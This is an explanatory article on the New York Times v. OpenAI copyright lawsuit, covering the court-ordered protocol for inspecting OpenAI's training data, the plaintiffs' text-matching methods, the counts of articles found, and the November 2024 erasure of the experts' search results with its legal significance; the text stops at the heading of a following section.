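# New York Times v. OpenAI: the inspection of training data and the erased search results

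## The lawsuit and the rules for inspecting OpenAI's training data

*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, usually called *New York Times v. OpenAI*, is a copyright lawsuit in the federal trial court in Manhattan. The Times filed it on 27 December 2023 against OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and its business partner Microsoft. The Times alleges that they copied millions of its articles without permission to build large language models, the programs that generate ChatGPT's answers. In October 2024 the court approved rules that let the Times and other newspapers search the text used to train OpenAI's models, on machines that OpenAI controlled. Six weeks later OpenAI's engineers made a change that erased or disordered search results on one of the machines. The two sides still disagree about what the newspapers' experts lost and why.

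The Authors Guild, which represents writers, brought a similar case in September 2023, before the Times sued (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Other publishers sued after the Times, including the Daily News and its sister papers, among them the Chicago Tribune, as well as the digital publisher Ziff Davis and the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The news site The Intercept is also a plaintiff. Court papers call these publishers the "News Plaintiffs", a term that in 2024 covered only the Times and the Daily News group. In April 2025, about a dozen of the cases against OpenAI were brought together before one judge, Sidney Stein. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who works under him, handles most of the disputes over evidence.

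OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked Judge Stein on 4 September 2026 for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. He has not ruled as of the start of December 2026. In late November, the next step in the authors' parallel case was a hearing that had not yet been scheduled, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

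### Why the contents of the training data matter

A copyright plaintiff has to prove that it owns a work and that the defendant copied it. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a doctrine of US law that permits some copying without a licence, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The plaintiffs must still show which works OpenAI copied.

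OpenAI has admitted in general terms that it trained on news articles, but it has admitted little about specific ones. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that the company trained its models on its own datasets and on a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public collection of billions of web pages, and that some of those pages contained news articles. It describes OpenAI's use of the particular articles in the lawsuit as "alleged use".

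The difference affects how much money the publishers could recover. Rijo (2026) explains in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that they assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. The difference also affects what the publishers must prove. At one discovery hearing, OpenAI asked for material to check whether the Times owned the works it was suing over. A lawyer for the Times called the job enormous, "because we are talking about 10 million plus works". Courthouse News reported that Judge Wang refused the request but said OpenAI could renew it if it told the Times which works it had used for training.

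The publishers could have proved only a small part of the copying from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI reports that its expert searched 20 million stored conversations and found 24 cases in which the chatbot had reproduced one of the articles word for word. The publishers say that OpenAI distorted that sample, but their own experts' counts, as OpenAI gives them, are also tiny. A model can learn from an article and hardly ever recite it, so finding out whether an article was in the training data requires inspecting that data.

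### Discovery and the route to the order

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant information. A party can demand documents, ask written questions, or serve a request for admission, which is a written demand that the other side admit or deny a stated fact. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers documents and electronic data, a party that receives a request can hand over copies or let the other side inspect the records as it keeps them in the ordinary course of business. A company with a warehouse full of paper may, within limits, let its opponent search the files at the opponent's own expense.

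AI developers have two further reasons to prefer inspection to handing over a copy. They argue that discovery into their systems would reveal trade secrets and reach far beyond the works at issue in a case, according to *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise. These arguments do not always succeed. On 27 January 2025, a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to produce a complete training dataset to the plaintiffs in a different lawsuit.

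In New York the Times served its first requests on 23 February 2024. It asked for documents about the use of its content in training, documents "sufficient to show to what extent and in what form" that content sat in the datasets or the models, and a complete list of every data sample. The Daily News group made similar requests in June. OpenAI replied to the Times that it would make the training data available for inspection under a protocol that the parties would negotiate. This offer did not directly answer some of the requests, including the one about how much of the Times's content was in the data. OpenAI's lawyers explained that the datasets were where the information "can be found, if it exists", according to a joint letter from The New York Times, Daily News and OpenAI, dated 1 November 2024 and filed the next day.

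The disagreement came before Judge Wang at a status conference on 12 September 2024, which Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Status of all 30 copyright lawsuits v. AI* (2024) called "massive". The conference covered the authors' cases as well as those of the Times, the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting, and the parties brought an eight-page table of unresolved disputes. The authors wanted OpenAI to admit or deny having trained on each of their books.

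The fullest account of what followed is in the motion for sanctions that the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed in July 2026, which presents one side's view but quotes the transcript. OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that the company did "not currently have tools to search" the datasets efficiently, and that a search would take OpenAI as long as it would take the plaintiffs, which was a very long time. Whether that was true became the subject of the 2026 motion. The company proposed that the plaintiffs run the searches themselves on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. Judge Wang asked why that would be more efficient, but she ordered the arrangement and told the parties to keep discussing how to equip the room.

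She described it as "a very, very tightly controlled environment", and it became known as the "sandbox". In their 2024 letter, The New York Times and Daily News credited the judge with the word. OpenAI rejected it in its half of the same letter, writing, "There is no 'sandbox.'" OpenAI said it had several hundred terabytes of text, too much to hand over, and had built a computing system so that its opponents could search the text.

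The two sides also blame each other for the delay. The publishers wrote that OpenAI refused to let them start without a protocol and "finally agreed" to one after months of negotiation. They said they gave notice of their first inspection two business days after the order. OpenAI answered that it had made the data available in early June, and that the October protocol was "effectively the same" as the one it had offered months before. Both accounts could be accurate, since the draft may have changed very little over four months of negotiation. If so, the weaknesses of the final text were already there in June, and lawyers on both sides had the summer to notice them.

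### The protocol of 4 October 2024

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024) sets out the rules in about eight pages. A stipulation is an agreement between the parties, and this one became a court order when Judge Wang signed it on 4 October, a day after the lawyers did. The order defines "Training Data" as the data used to train the relevant OpenAI models. OpenAI may add to the data it makes available, and the plaintiffs may ask for more.

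Inspections take place at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco or at another secure location that OpenAI chooses, between 8:30 a.m. and 5:00 p.m. on business days, after five days' notice. Programs that search hundreds of terabytes need to run overnight, so the order also requires OpenAI, if the plaintiffs give notice, to make "a reasonable effort" to keep the data accessible to automated searches around the clock, for several days at a stretch if necessary.

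The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts work in a locked room, on a laptop networked to a host computer that holds the data. The laptop may not connect to anything else without authorisation. The order calls the two machines together the "secured computer". OpenAI supplies the data as it keeps it in the ordinary course of business, which is the language of Rule 34. It also gives the plaintiffs, before they arrive, a README file with a directory of the data and short descriptions of its layout, its format and how to search it. OpenAI must also provide adequate tools for viewing and searching the data, and keep someone on site for technical problems.

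If the experts want other software, they must hold a licence for it and deliver it to OpenAI seven days ahead, at their own expense. OpenAI installs it. The program must be reasonably necessary for the review, and OpenAI may not unreasonably refuse it. The same procedure applies to files. These would include the text of the newspapers' own articles, which the experts need on the machine to look for matches. OpenAI therefore sees much of its opponents' method before they run any searches.

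Nobody may bring a phone, camera, computer or storage drive into the room. The experts take notes on a separate computer, and at the end of each day they may copy those notes to a drive while OpenAI supervises. The notes may identify particular files and include statistics, such as the number of hits, the size of a file or a match score, but they may not include any of the training text. The experts may also save notes temporarily on the secured computer without giving up work-product protection, the rule that shields material a party prepares for a lawsuit from its opponent. But they may not encrypt their notes, so notes saved on that computer, which OpenAI runs, have only legal protection.

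OpenAI's staff may watch the inspection only from outside the room, and only to make sure that no one copies or transmits data without permission. There must be a second, unmonitored room nearby with internet access where the plaintiffs' team can talk. Everyone who reviews the data must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI must receive each person's name at least five business days before their first visit. On the day of a visit, reviewers must show government photo identification and sign a log with the times they enter and leave.

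All of the training data is labeled "Highly Confidential – Attorneys' Eyes Only". Such a label generally keeps material from the client's own staff, and here it limits access to the people allowed under an earlier protective order. The plaintiffs can challenge the label in writing, document by document, but it remains in force until OpenAI withdraws it or the court overrules it.

### Getting one article out of the room

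If an expert for the Times finds the full text of a Times article in the training data, she cannot photograph the screen or paste the passage into her notes. To attach it to her report as an exhibit, she can create a folder named "Print Request" on the secured computer and save the passage there. At the top she must give the filename, file path and line numbers where she found it, or other details that identify the location as precisely. This requirement is sensible for both sides, because the Times can show where the article appears in the data and OpenAI can check the same lines.

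She then tells OpenAI that the folder is ready. A "print" here is an electronic copy that OpenAI has marked with the confidentiality label and a Bates number, the running page number that lawyers use to cite evidence. OpenAI has seven business days, until Wednesday of the following week, either to send the copy to the Times's lawyers or to object that the request is excessive, unjustified or for a purpose the order does not permit. If it objects, the two sides have three business days to confer, until the Monday after that. If they still disagree, the Times may ask the judge to decide. A dispute over one article can therefore take two weeks to reach the court, and the judge has no deadline for deciding it.

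For a handful of exhibits this is slow but workable. It works much less well for a large search, because the plaintiffs may print only "reasonable and limited portions" of the data or of the notes they take on the secured computer. By 1 November 2024 The New York Times and Daily News were reporting that their experts had already found millions of their works, despite technical trouble in the first weeks. An expert can type a total into the note-taking computer and carry it out that evening, but long lists of matches and the programs that produced them mostly had to stay on OpenAI's machines.

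### What the order leaves out

The order does not require OpenAI to back up anything the plaintiffs' experts save on the inspection machines. OpenAI also does not have to warn the experts before an engineer reconfigures or restarts a machine, leave the machines alone during an inspection, or record what its engineers do. The experts sign in and out every day, but the people who can alter the machines do not. The closest thing to a safeguard is OpenAI's general promise to cooperate reasonably on technical concerns.

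OpenAI could cite two clauses to argue that the plaintiffs carried the risk of losing saved work. One is the clause on notes, which includes the word "temporarily". The other requires the plaintiffs to clear the room of notes, documents and "all other physical materials" after each day's inspection, and under it OpenAI is not responsible for anything they leave behind. This second clause is a poor fit for computer files because it deals with things left in a room. The experts also could not have emptied the secured computer every evening, since the order forbids them to take away electronic records of the training data except through the procedures above. The provision for searches lasting several days also makes little sense unless the results can stay on the machine in the meantime. The word "temporarily" is the better argument for OpenAI, although it appears in a sentence about legal privilege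 and sets no time limit.

The drafters seem to have adapted a template for inspecting source code, which is common in patent and software cases, and this may explain the gap. The clause on software requires OpenAI to install programs on the "Source Code Computers", a term that appears nowhere else in the order. In a source code inspection, a specialist reads a program on a locked-down laptop and asks for some pages of it. The main danger is that secrets will leak, and such a template guards against that thoroughly. A reader of source code does not normally leave weeks of computed results on the other side's machine, so the people who wrote the template had little reason to protect such results.

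OpenAI still had the ordinary duty to preserve evidence, which applies in any lawsuit regardless of what an inspection protocol contains. The parties could also have filled the gap in the protocol at any time, by agreeing in writing or by showing the judge good cause to amend it.

On 20 March 2025, four months after the erasure of 14 November 2024, Judge Wang approved a second agreement, this time for data held by Microsoft. The agreement, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), covers data used to "post-train" OpenAI's models, which means adjusting them after they have learned from a huge mass of text. Microsoft said it had taken no part in the other stages of training, and the plaintiffs reserved the right to dispute that. The Center for Investigative Reporting joined the Times and the Daily News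 group as a party to the agreement.

Most of the order's text is the same, word for word, including the "Print Request" folder, the seven business days and the stray "Source Code Computers". Microsoft chooses the location. The order omits the README file, so these plaintiffs were not entitled to a written guide to the data in advance. It still doesn't require backups of saved results or set any rule about changes to the machines. Lawyers for the Times and the Daily News group signed it after they had told the court about the loss of their experts' work. If Microsoft made them any promise about backups, it is not in the order.

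## How the plaintiffs' experts searched the data and what they found

The experts for the Times and the Daily News group began their inspection in San Francisco in mid-October 2024. The laptop in the locked room connected them to a much larger system, which OpenAI described in its 1 November joint letter with the Times and the Daily News. OpenAI had put the training text into an object store, which keeps each file as a separate item and sends it over a network on request. It had built a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a larger computer, for the searches, and it protected the connections with firewalls and a virtual private network. It had also installed hundreds of software tools and tens of gigabytes of the plaintiffs' own data (50 gigabytes would hold ten million articles at about five kilobytes of plain text each).

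OpenAI called the text "unstructured", meaning it has no reliable author, publisher or date fields to sort by. An object store can also only retrieve files by name, not search their contents, so a program has to fetch and read the files to find which ones contain a Times article.

### The first three weeks

Both sides agree that the system kept failing at first but disagree about why. The New York Times and Daily News counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, which cut their experts off from the data for many hours. They also complained that OpenAI had shut down searches already under way. OpenAI answered that the experts had apparently caused the failures by overwhelming the file system with "malformed searches", and that the failures stopped once the experts adopted basic techniques for managing resources. It also wrote that teams from the Authors Guild case and two other lawsuits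 had inspected the data without such problems.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because a program that requests millions of files at once can easily overload this kind of storage. But the experts may not deserve all the blame. OpenAI had built the system for searches of this kind, and the letter lists stress-testing among the steps OpenAI took after the failures. OpenAI also didn't say how heavily the other teams had searched, so their trouble-free visits are weak evidence that the experts caused the failures.

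The plaintiffs also said that OpenAI refused to install some software packages they had supplied in advance, delayed others and installed others badly. OpenAI said the plaintiffs had sent hundreds of irrelevant requests, including requests for geographical and audio data programs and for software that does not exist. The experts may have asked for whole bundles of data-analysis tools. Under the protocol, they had to deliver any program a week before they could use it, so they had a reason to ask for too much at the start.

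By 1 November the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the room, or about two people each working day, and wrote that they were "nowhere near done". OpenAI replied in 2024 that it had offered in mid-October to run some of the better-defined searches itself, but that the plaintiffs had never sent the information it needed. In their 2026 motion, which asks the judge to make OpenAI pay for the time spent in the room, the News Plaintiffs also describe dozens of emails and calls and many trips across the country.

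### What counts as finding an article

The most reliable way to find a newspaper's articles in the training data is to search for their text, which the plaintiffs say they had given OpenAI along with the titles, authors and web addresses. Searching for the newspaper's web address or its reporters' names is easiest but would miss many copies. OpenAI ran scripts that pulled chunks of readable text out of each web page's code and could leave behind the title, the byline and other details stored elsewhere on the page. Other websites also repost articles under their own addresses.

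The strictest test looks for exact matches. A program computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, for each article and each document in the data, and identical texts have identical hashes. The test is fast, and the matches it finds are almost never wrong. However, it misses copies with even a small difference, such as a missing comma or an extra line that says "Subscribe now".

Searches for copied text often compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. According to PPC Land, the Times and the Daily News group are asking for summary judgment only on articles that have at least 80 percent of their three-word sequences in the defendants' copy and share a 16-word sequence with it. The comparison leaves out quoted material and any character that isn't a letter.

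An 800-word article in which no three-word sequence occurs twice contains 798 such sequences, and changing one word in the middle destroys three of them. Changing 53 evenly spaced words would destroy 159 sequences and leave just over 80 percent intact, but no unchanged run would be longer than 14 words, so the copy would fail the 16-word condition.

A very long document might contain a large share of an article's three-word sequences by chance, because sequences such as "one of the" occur everywhere. Also requiring a shared run of 16 words helps exclude these matches, since such a run rarely happens by chance. Two reporters who quote the same speech will still produce one, so it makes sense to remove quotations first.

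Ziff Davis uses a different test, which compares single words. An exact match requires at least 95 percent "containment", the share of one text's words that also occur in the other. A revised version of an article requires at least 80 percent containment and a Jaccard similarity above 50 percent. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number in both texts combined.

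Suppose an article has 400 distinct words, a document in the training data has 600, and they share 340. Containment is 340/400, or 85 percent, and Jaccard similarity is 340/660, or 52 percent, so the document passes. If a document with 5,000 distinct words shared the same 340, containment would still be 85 percent, but Jaccard similarity would be 340/5,060, or 7 percent. Such a document probably contains the article's words only because it is long.

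All of these tests can miss articles that OpenAI's processing has split into chunks. If half of an article is in one chunk and half in another, each chunk contains only about 50 percent of the article's three-word sequences and fails the test, even though the data contains the whole article. The experts would have to add up the matches across chunks. The threshold also affects the case, because the plaintiffs would leave the articles below it to a jury.

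### Scanning and indexing

A program can search a large collection of text, or corpus, by scanning it or by using an index. A scan reads the corpus from beginning to end and checks each passage. An index is a reorganised record of the corpus that a program builds once and can then use to look up any phrase without rereading the whole corpus.

If the corpus were 300 terabytes and the machine read one gigabyte a second, one scan would take 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days. Ten parallel processes, each reading at that speed, would finish in a little over eight hours if the storage could keep up. A single process that ran only during the hours the protocol allowed, from 8:30 to 5:00, would need about ten business days.

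A scan this long also has to save its progress. A dozen disruptions in a week is one every 14 hours on average, so a three-and-a-half-day scan that restarted from the beginning after each one would never finish.

The number of articles makes little difference to the search time. An 800-word article contains 785 overlapping sequences of 16 words, so ten million articles contain about 7.9 billion. If the program stores each sequence as an eight-byte fingerprint, the full list takes up 63 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a large server. The program then scans the corpus once, checking every run of 16 words against the list. It runs the slower 80 percent test only on documents that produce a match. But a new question can require a new scan. If the experts discovered that OpenAI's scripts had changed the text in a way they hadn't allowed for, they might have to spend another three and a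 half days scanning it again.

With an index, the experts could get an answer in a fraction of a second. A suffix array, one common type, lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. All the places where a phrase occurs are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program finds them by repeatedly halving the range it has to search. For a corpus of five trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps.

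Researchers have built several tools for searching public corpora. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia, Magnusson and colleagues, 2023) combines programs that compute counts across a whole corpus with an index for looking up phrases. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) uses suffix arrays, which *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu, Choi and colleagues, 2025) replaces with a compressed index. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) finds passages in the training data of the open OLMo language models that match a model's answer word for word.

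| Tool | Amount of text | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|
| What's In My Big Data | More than 35 terabytes | Runs on one standard server |
| Infini-gram | 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) | Counts a phrase in about 20 milliseconds; the index takes 7 bytes per token |
| Infini-gram mini | 83 terabytes | 99 days to build on one 128-core machine; the index is 44 percent of the size of the text |
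| OLMoTrace | 4.6 trillion tokens | About 4.5 seconds per answer |

OpenAI's several hundred terabytes would take much more work to index. At four bytes of text per token, 300 terabytes is 75 trillion tokens, and an infini-gram index of it would take up 525 terabytes. The compressed index would need about 132 terabytes, but at the published speed one machine would take almost a year to build it. A hundred machines could do it in a few days. The tool for building the compressed index came out months after the inspection began.

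Scanning was probably the better choice for experts who had a fixed list of articles and a single virtual machine. An index would have made more sense if shared, since at least five groups of plaintiffs inspected OpenAI's training data and could all have used the same one.

### Testing the model instead

Researchers have also tried to learn what a model was trained on without seeing the data. A membership inference test measures how well the model predicts a text, on the theory that it will do unusually well on text it has seen. A good prediction is weak evidence that OpenAI used a particular article, because the article may be formulaic or quoted on other websites. The test can also miss an article that was used, since one that appeared once among trillions of words may leave almost no trace. Duan, Suri, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large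 Language Models?*, found that in most settings such tests barely beat random guessing. Zhang, Das, Kamath and colleagues (2024) made a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Researchers can't know how often a test gives false alarms without articles that are just like the disputed ones but were certainly not in the training data, and these are very hard to get. Articles published after training won't do, because they cover different events.

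Getting a model to reproduce an article is much better evidence, but it rarely works. OpenAI reports that experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on versions of the models unavailable to the public. According to OpenAI, they extracted partial text from fewer than 2.6 percent of those publishers' works, averaging less than 4.4 percent of each work's text. The experts found far more by searching the training data.

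### How many works the experts found

On 1 November 2024, The New York Times and Daily News reported a partial count of "millions" of works in the training data. OpenAI described the same result as "millions of hits". A hit is a text match, and one article can produce many.

The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) reports more than 66 million records of Times content in Common Crawl, of which at least 16 million are unique, or about four records for every unique one. The unique records still far outnumber the 6,030,928 articles that the Times is suing over. They include material from the Times's cooking, product-review and sports sites, and a record need not be an article.

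The complaints also give counts for WebText, the dataset that OpenAI built for its GPT-2 model from links posted on Reddit. OpenAI published a list of the websites that appeared most often in it, and the New York Times' site was fifth, with 333,160 entries. Daily News' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) counts 145,220 entries for its eight newspapers, including 44,134 from the New York Daily News and 38,779 from the Chicago Tribune. For WebText2, the larger version that OpenAI used for GPT-3, the Times had to rely on a public imitation, which contained 209,707 of its web addresses. All these figures came from outside the locked room in San Francisco, where the inspection let the experts check OpenAI's own copies.

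In November 2024, OpenAI put the number of works in the lawsuit at nearly 20 million for the Times and the Daily News group alone. By September 2026, the number was 10.8 million for all five groups of publishers. Unless OpenAI counted differently in 2024, the Times and the Daily News group must have dropped at least nine million works.

The plaintiffs' experts contend that OpenAI used 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles in training, or 58 percent. PPC Land reports both counts from OpenAI's brief, though its article elsewhere describes all 10.8 million as copied. OpenAI argues that there is no evidence that it copied the other 4.5 million. The plaintiffs have to prove copying, so a lack of evidence is a serious problem for them, but it doesn't show that those articles were never in the data. Some may have matched too weakly to count. Others may have been in files that the experts never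 saw, because OpenAI had promised to provide only the training data "that it locates after a reasonable search".

Finding an article in a dataset also doesn't prove that a model learned from it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that OpenAI's filtered version of Common Crawl held 410 billion tokens, but that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only about 180 billion tokens from it, or 44 percent. An article that appeared there once therefore had a less than even chance of being used. An article in WebText2, which OpenAI considered higher in quality, would have been used about three times. Whether an article was used in training matters less for the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI infringed their copyrights when it acquired the articles, since OpenAI had to copy an article to put it in a dataset.

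OpenAI has made a similar distinction about the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a collection of more than 1.8 million articles published between 1987 and 2007. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI obtained it under a licence for non-commercial research. OpenAI denies using it to fine-tune GPT-3, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary of the brief OpenAI filed on 23 October. In the brief, OpenAI also disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the articles, issues that a search of the training data cannot settle.

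## What was erased on 14 November 2024, and whether it was evidence

On Thursday 14 November 2024, in the fifth week of the experts' inspection, OpenAI's engineers changed one of the two virtual machines set aside for the Times and the Daily News group. The change left the programs and search results that the experts had saved there missing or in disorder. OpenAI's letter of 1 November had described one machine, but a second had been added by the 14th.

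### The letters of 20 and 22 November

OpenAI recovered much of the material, but on 19 November the plaintiffs learned that they could not use what it had recovered. The next day they wrote to Judge Wang, and Jennifer Maisel, one of their lawyers, filed a declaration. Unlike a lawyer's letter, a declaration can be treated as evidence because the signer attests to the facts under penalty of perjury.

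MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* quotes the letter. The plaintiffs wrote that OpenAI engineers had erased all their "programs and search result data" on one machine, and that the folder structure and file names were "irretrievably lost". They said that without these, the recovered data was unreliable and could not be used to show where OpenAI had used the copied articles in building its models, and that their experts and lawyers would have to redo a week's work. They added that they had "no reason to believe" anyone had erased the files on purpose.

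In the letter, the plaintiffs repeated their 1 November request for an order that OpenAI identify and admit which of their works it had used to train each GPT model. The erasure gave them a new argument for the order. OpenAI, they wrote, "is in the best position to search its own datasets". Both sides had more at stake than a week's work, because the more the judge blamed OpenAI's system, the stronger the case would be for making OpenAI do the searching.

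OpenAI replied late on Friday 22 November. Its lawyers, quoted by Wiggers (2024) in *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*, denied that the company had deleted any evidence. They said that the plaintiffs had asked for a configuration change to one of several machines, and that the change removed the folder structure and some file names from one hard drive, which was "supposed to be used as a temporary cache". A cache stores copies of data that a program can fetch or compute again. "In any event," the lawyers wrote, "there is no reason to think that any files were actually lost."

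The legal news service Mealey's (*OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results*, 2024) said the question for the judge was whether the material had been deleted or "merely reformatted", in which case the plaintiffs could run their searches again.

### How far the two accounts conflict

In both accounts, a change by OpenAI's engineers removed the folder structure from a drive that held the experts' work, and most of the contents survived.

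This can happen because a computer stores the contents of a file separately from its name and folder. The drive has a directory that links each name to the place where the contents are stored. A change that wipes or rebuilds the directory may leave the contents untouched. Recovery software can then scan the drive for patterns that mark the start of a file, such as the first few bytes of a spreadsheet, and copy out the files it finds. It can't restore a name that appears nowhere in the contents, so it usually gives each file a number.

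If something like this happened, OpenAI could correctly say that no files were lost, and the plaintiffs could correctly say that the structure was gone for good. They still disagree on some facts. The plaintiffs wrote that OpenAI recovered "much" of the data, which implies that some is missing. OpenAI wrote that the change removed only "some" of the file names.

The parties also disagree about who was at fault. OpenAI's engineers were working on the machine because the plaintiffs had requested a configuration change, but that request did not mean the plaintiffs accepted the loss of the data on it. OpenAI ran the machines, so the plaintiffs had to ask its engineers to make such a change.

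The point about the cache is stronger. Virtual machines rented from cloud companies often come with a fast local drive for temporary files, and resizing or rebuilding the machine can wipe it. Experienced engineers don't keep the only copy of anything important on such a drive, but its speed makes it attractive for searching hundreds of terabytes. Whether the experts were careless depends on whether OpenAI had told them the drive was temporary and had given them enough permanent storage. The October protocol, which has no rule on backups, doesn't settle this.

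Even by OpenAI's account, its engineers had the last chance to prevent the loss. Copying a drive before changing its configuration is a routine precaution, and they could have asked the experts what was on it. The experts might have been able to keep a second copy on their other virtual machine, but under the protocol they could not take most of their results out of the room. So OpenAI seems to bear more of the responsibility, though not necessarily all of it.

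### What a result loses with its file name

A week's work could become useless even though most of its contents survived, as an invented example shows. Suppose OpenAI has three datasets, A, B and C, and trained an older model on A and a newer one on B and C. Each dataset consists of a thousand numbered files. An expert writes a program that reads the files one at a time and saves the matches from each in a results file with the same number, inside a folder named after the dataset.

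One results file, number 412 in the folder for dataset B, contains this line:

*article 48213, match 94 percent, line 22107*

The expert can read this as a nearly complete copy of Times article 48,213, starting at line 22,107 of file 412 in dataset B. OpenAI therefore had the article in the data for its newer model. The expert can ask OpenAI to print the passage because she has the location the protocol requires.

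After the accident, the same results file is called "recovered-0093" and is in a single folder with thousands of others. The line about article 48,213 is intact, but the line number 22,107 doesn't identify the source file, because up to three thousand files in the training data have a line with that number. The expert still has a sign that the article is somewhere in OpenAI's data, but she can no longer tell which dataset it came from or which model OpenAI trained on it, and she can't ask for a printout.

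This would matter a great deal to the newspapers, because they wanted to know which works OpenAI had used for each model. In the joint letter of 1 November, the News Plaintiffs listed eight families of models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4o.

When folder names are lost, an expert who fixed a mistake in her program and ran it again may also be unable to tell the correct results from the earlier ones. Programs also call one another by name, so they can stop working when recovery software renames them.

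In this example, losing the names would have mattered very little if the expert had chosen to have her program write the dataset and file number on every line. But judging from their complaint, the plaintiffs' programs seem to have relied on folders and file names for at least some of this information.

She might also work out which file the results came from. A program could check line 22,107 in each of the three thousand files for article 48,213, then check for the other matches in "recovered-0093", until only one file had them all on the right lines. But with hundreds of terabytes of text, this could mean reading much of the data again. Rerunning the original search would take a similar effort, and OpenAI's experts would find the new results harder to challenge than a reconstruction.

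### Evidence and work product

The engineers' change affected files that the plaintiffs' experts had made while searching OpenAI's training data. *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) has "Key Evidence Vanishes" in its headline, but neither side said that any of the training data, the most direct evidence of what OpenAI copied, had vanished.

In their letter, the plaintiffs call the lost material "work product", the category that shields the experts' notes from OpenAI under the protocol. Search programs and unfinished results fit this category well because they reveal what the lawyers are looking for and how. Evidence is material that a party can use to prove a fact to the court. The same file can become evidence later. When an expert relies on a table of matches in her report, for example, the other side is entitled to see the data behind it.

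Most of what the experts lost was probably still at the earlier stage, since they were a few weeks into a search that was far from finished. "Potential evidence", the phrase in Wiggers's headline, is therefore more accurate than "key evidence". OpenAI's denial that it had deleted any evidence was defensible only in a narrow sense, because the files were a step towards proof of copying and the plaintiffs had to repeat that step.

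OpenAI had provided two machines for searching its training data, and the missing files were the experts' own. Some press reports gave a different impression. Futurism's *File Error* reported that OpenAI had given the lawyers two massive caches of training data files and that "a ton of evidentiary files" then went missing. A reader could easily conclude from this that OpenAI had lost part of its training data.

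The amount of lost work is also easy to overstate. Several reports mention 150 hours, but this was roughly the total time the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts had spent searching since 1 November, as Wiggers makes clear. In their letter, the plaintiffs put the loss at a week's work. There were 14 weekdays from 1 to 20 November, so at an even pace a week's work would be about 54 of the 150 hours, plus the computers' running time. Yadav wrote that the plaintiffs had to redo "weeks of work", which is more than they claimed.

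### Whether the erasure was spoliation

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. For electronic records, federal courts apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers information that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit but lost because it failed to take reasonable steps. The rule applies only if nobody can restore the information or replace it through further discovery. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures to cure the harm. The most severe penalties, such as telling a jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

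Whether OpenAI had a duty to preserve these files is debatable. The Times had sued almost a year earlier, and OpenAI controlled the machines. OpenAI could say that its duty covered its own records, not files its opponents chose to save on a borrowed computer. The plaintiffs could answer that the protocol kept them from taking the files away, so only OpenAI could protect them. The plaintiffs' argument is stronger, at least for files on a permanent drive. It would be much weaker if OpenAI had clearly told them that the drive was a cache.

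A claim of spoliation would probably fail because the erased results could be replaced. The training data was still there, and running the same search program over it with the same settings would give the same matches. The experts had to rewrite or repair their programs and wait for them to finish, but nothing suggests that any match was beyond recovery. The plaintiffs also said they had no reason to suspect that the erasure was intentional, which would have ruled out the severe penalties unless new facts emerged.

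The plaintiffs still lost time and money. A judge can deal with that without finding spoliation, for example by making one side pay for work that the other has to repeat. The News Plaintiffs mention the erasure as background in their July 2026 motion for sanctions. None of the five sanctions they request is specifically for the erasure, but one is a general request for fees and costs, including those of on-site inspections, which could cover the week of repeated work.

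Judge Wang does not appear to have ruled on who was to blame. *Judge: OpenAI Must Produce Social Media* (Mealey's, 5 December 2024) described both sides' filings on the erasure but reported decisions only on other disputes. The 2026 motion mentions no ruling either, and goes directly from the letter of 20 November to another three months of negotiation over searches that OpenAI would run for the plaintiffs.

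In December 2024 Yadav suggested that the loss could prove "a significant hurdle" for the newspapers. The loss slowed them down, but a week's lost work in November can't have much affected the total of 6.3 million articles that the publishers' experts eventually reached.

### Three other deletions in the litigation

The parties have accused each other of destroying other material too, and in some of those disputes the case for spoliation is stronger.

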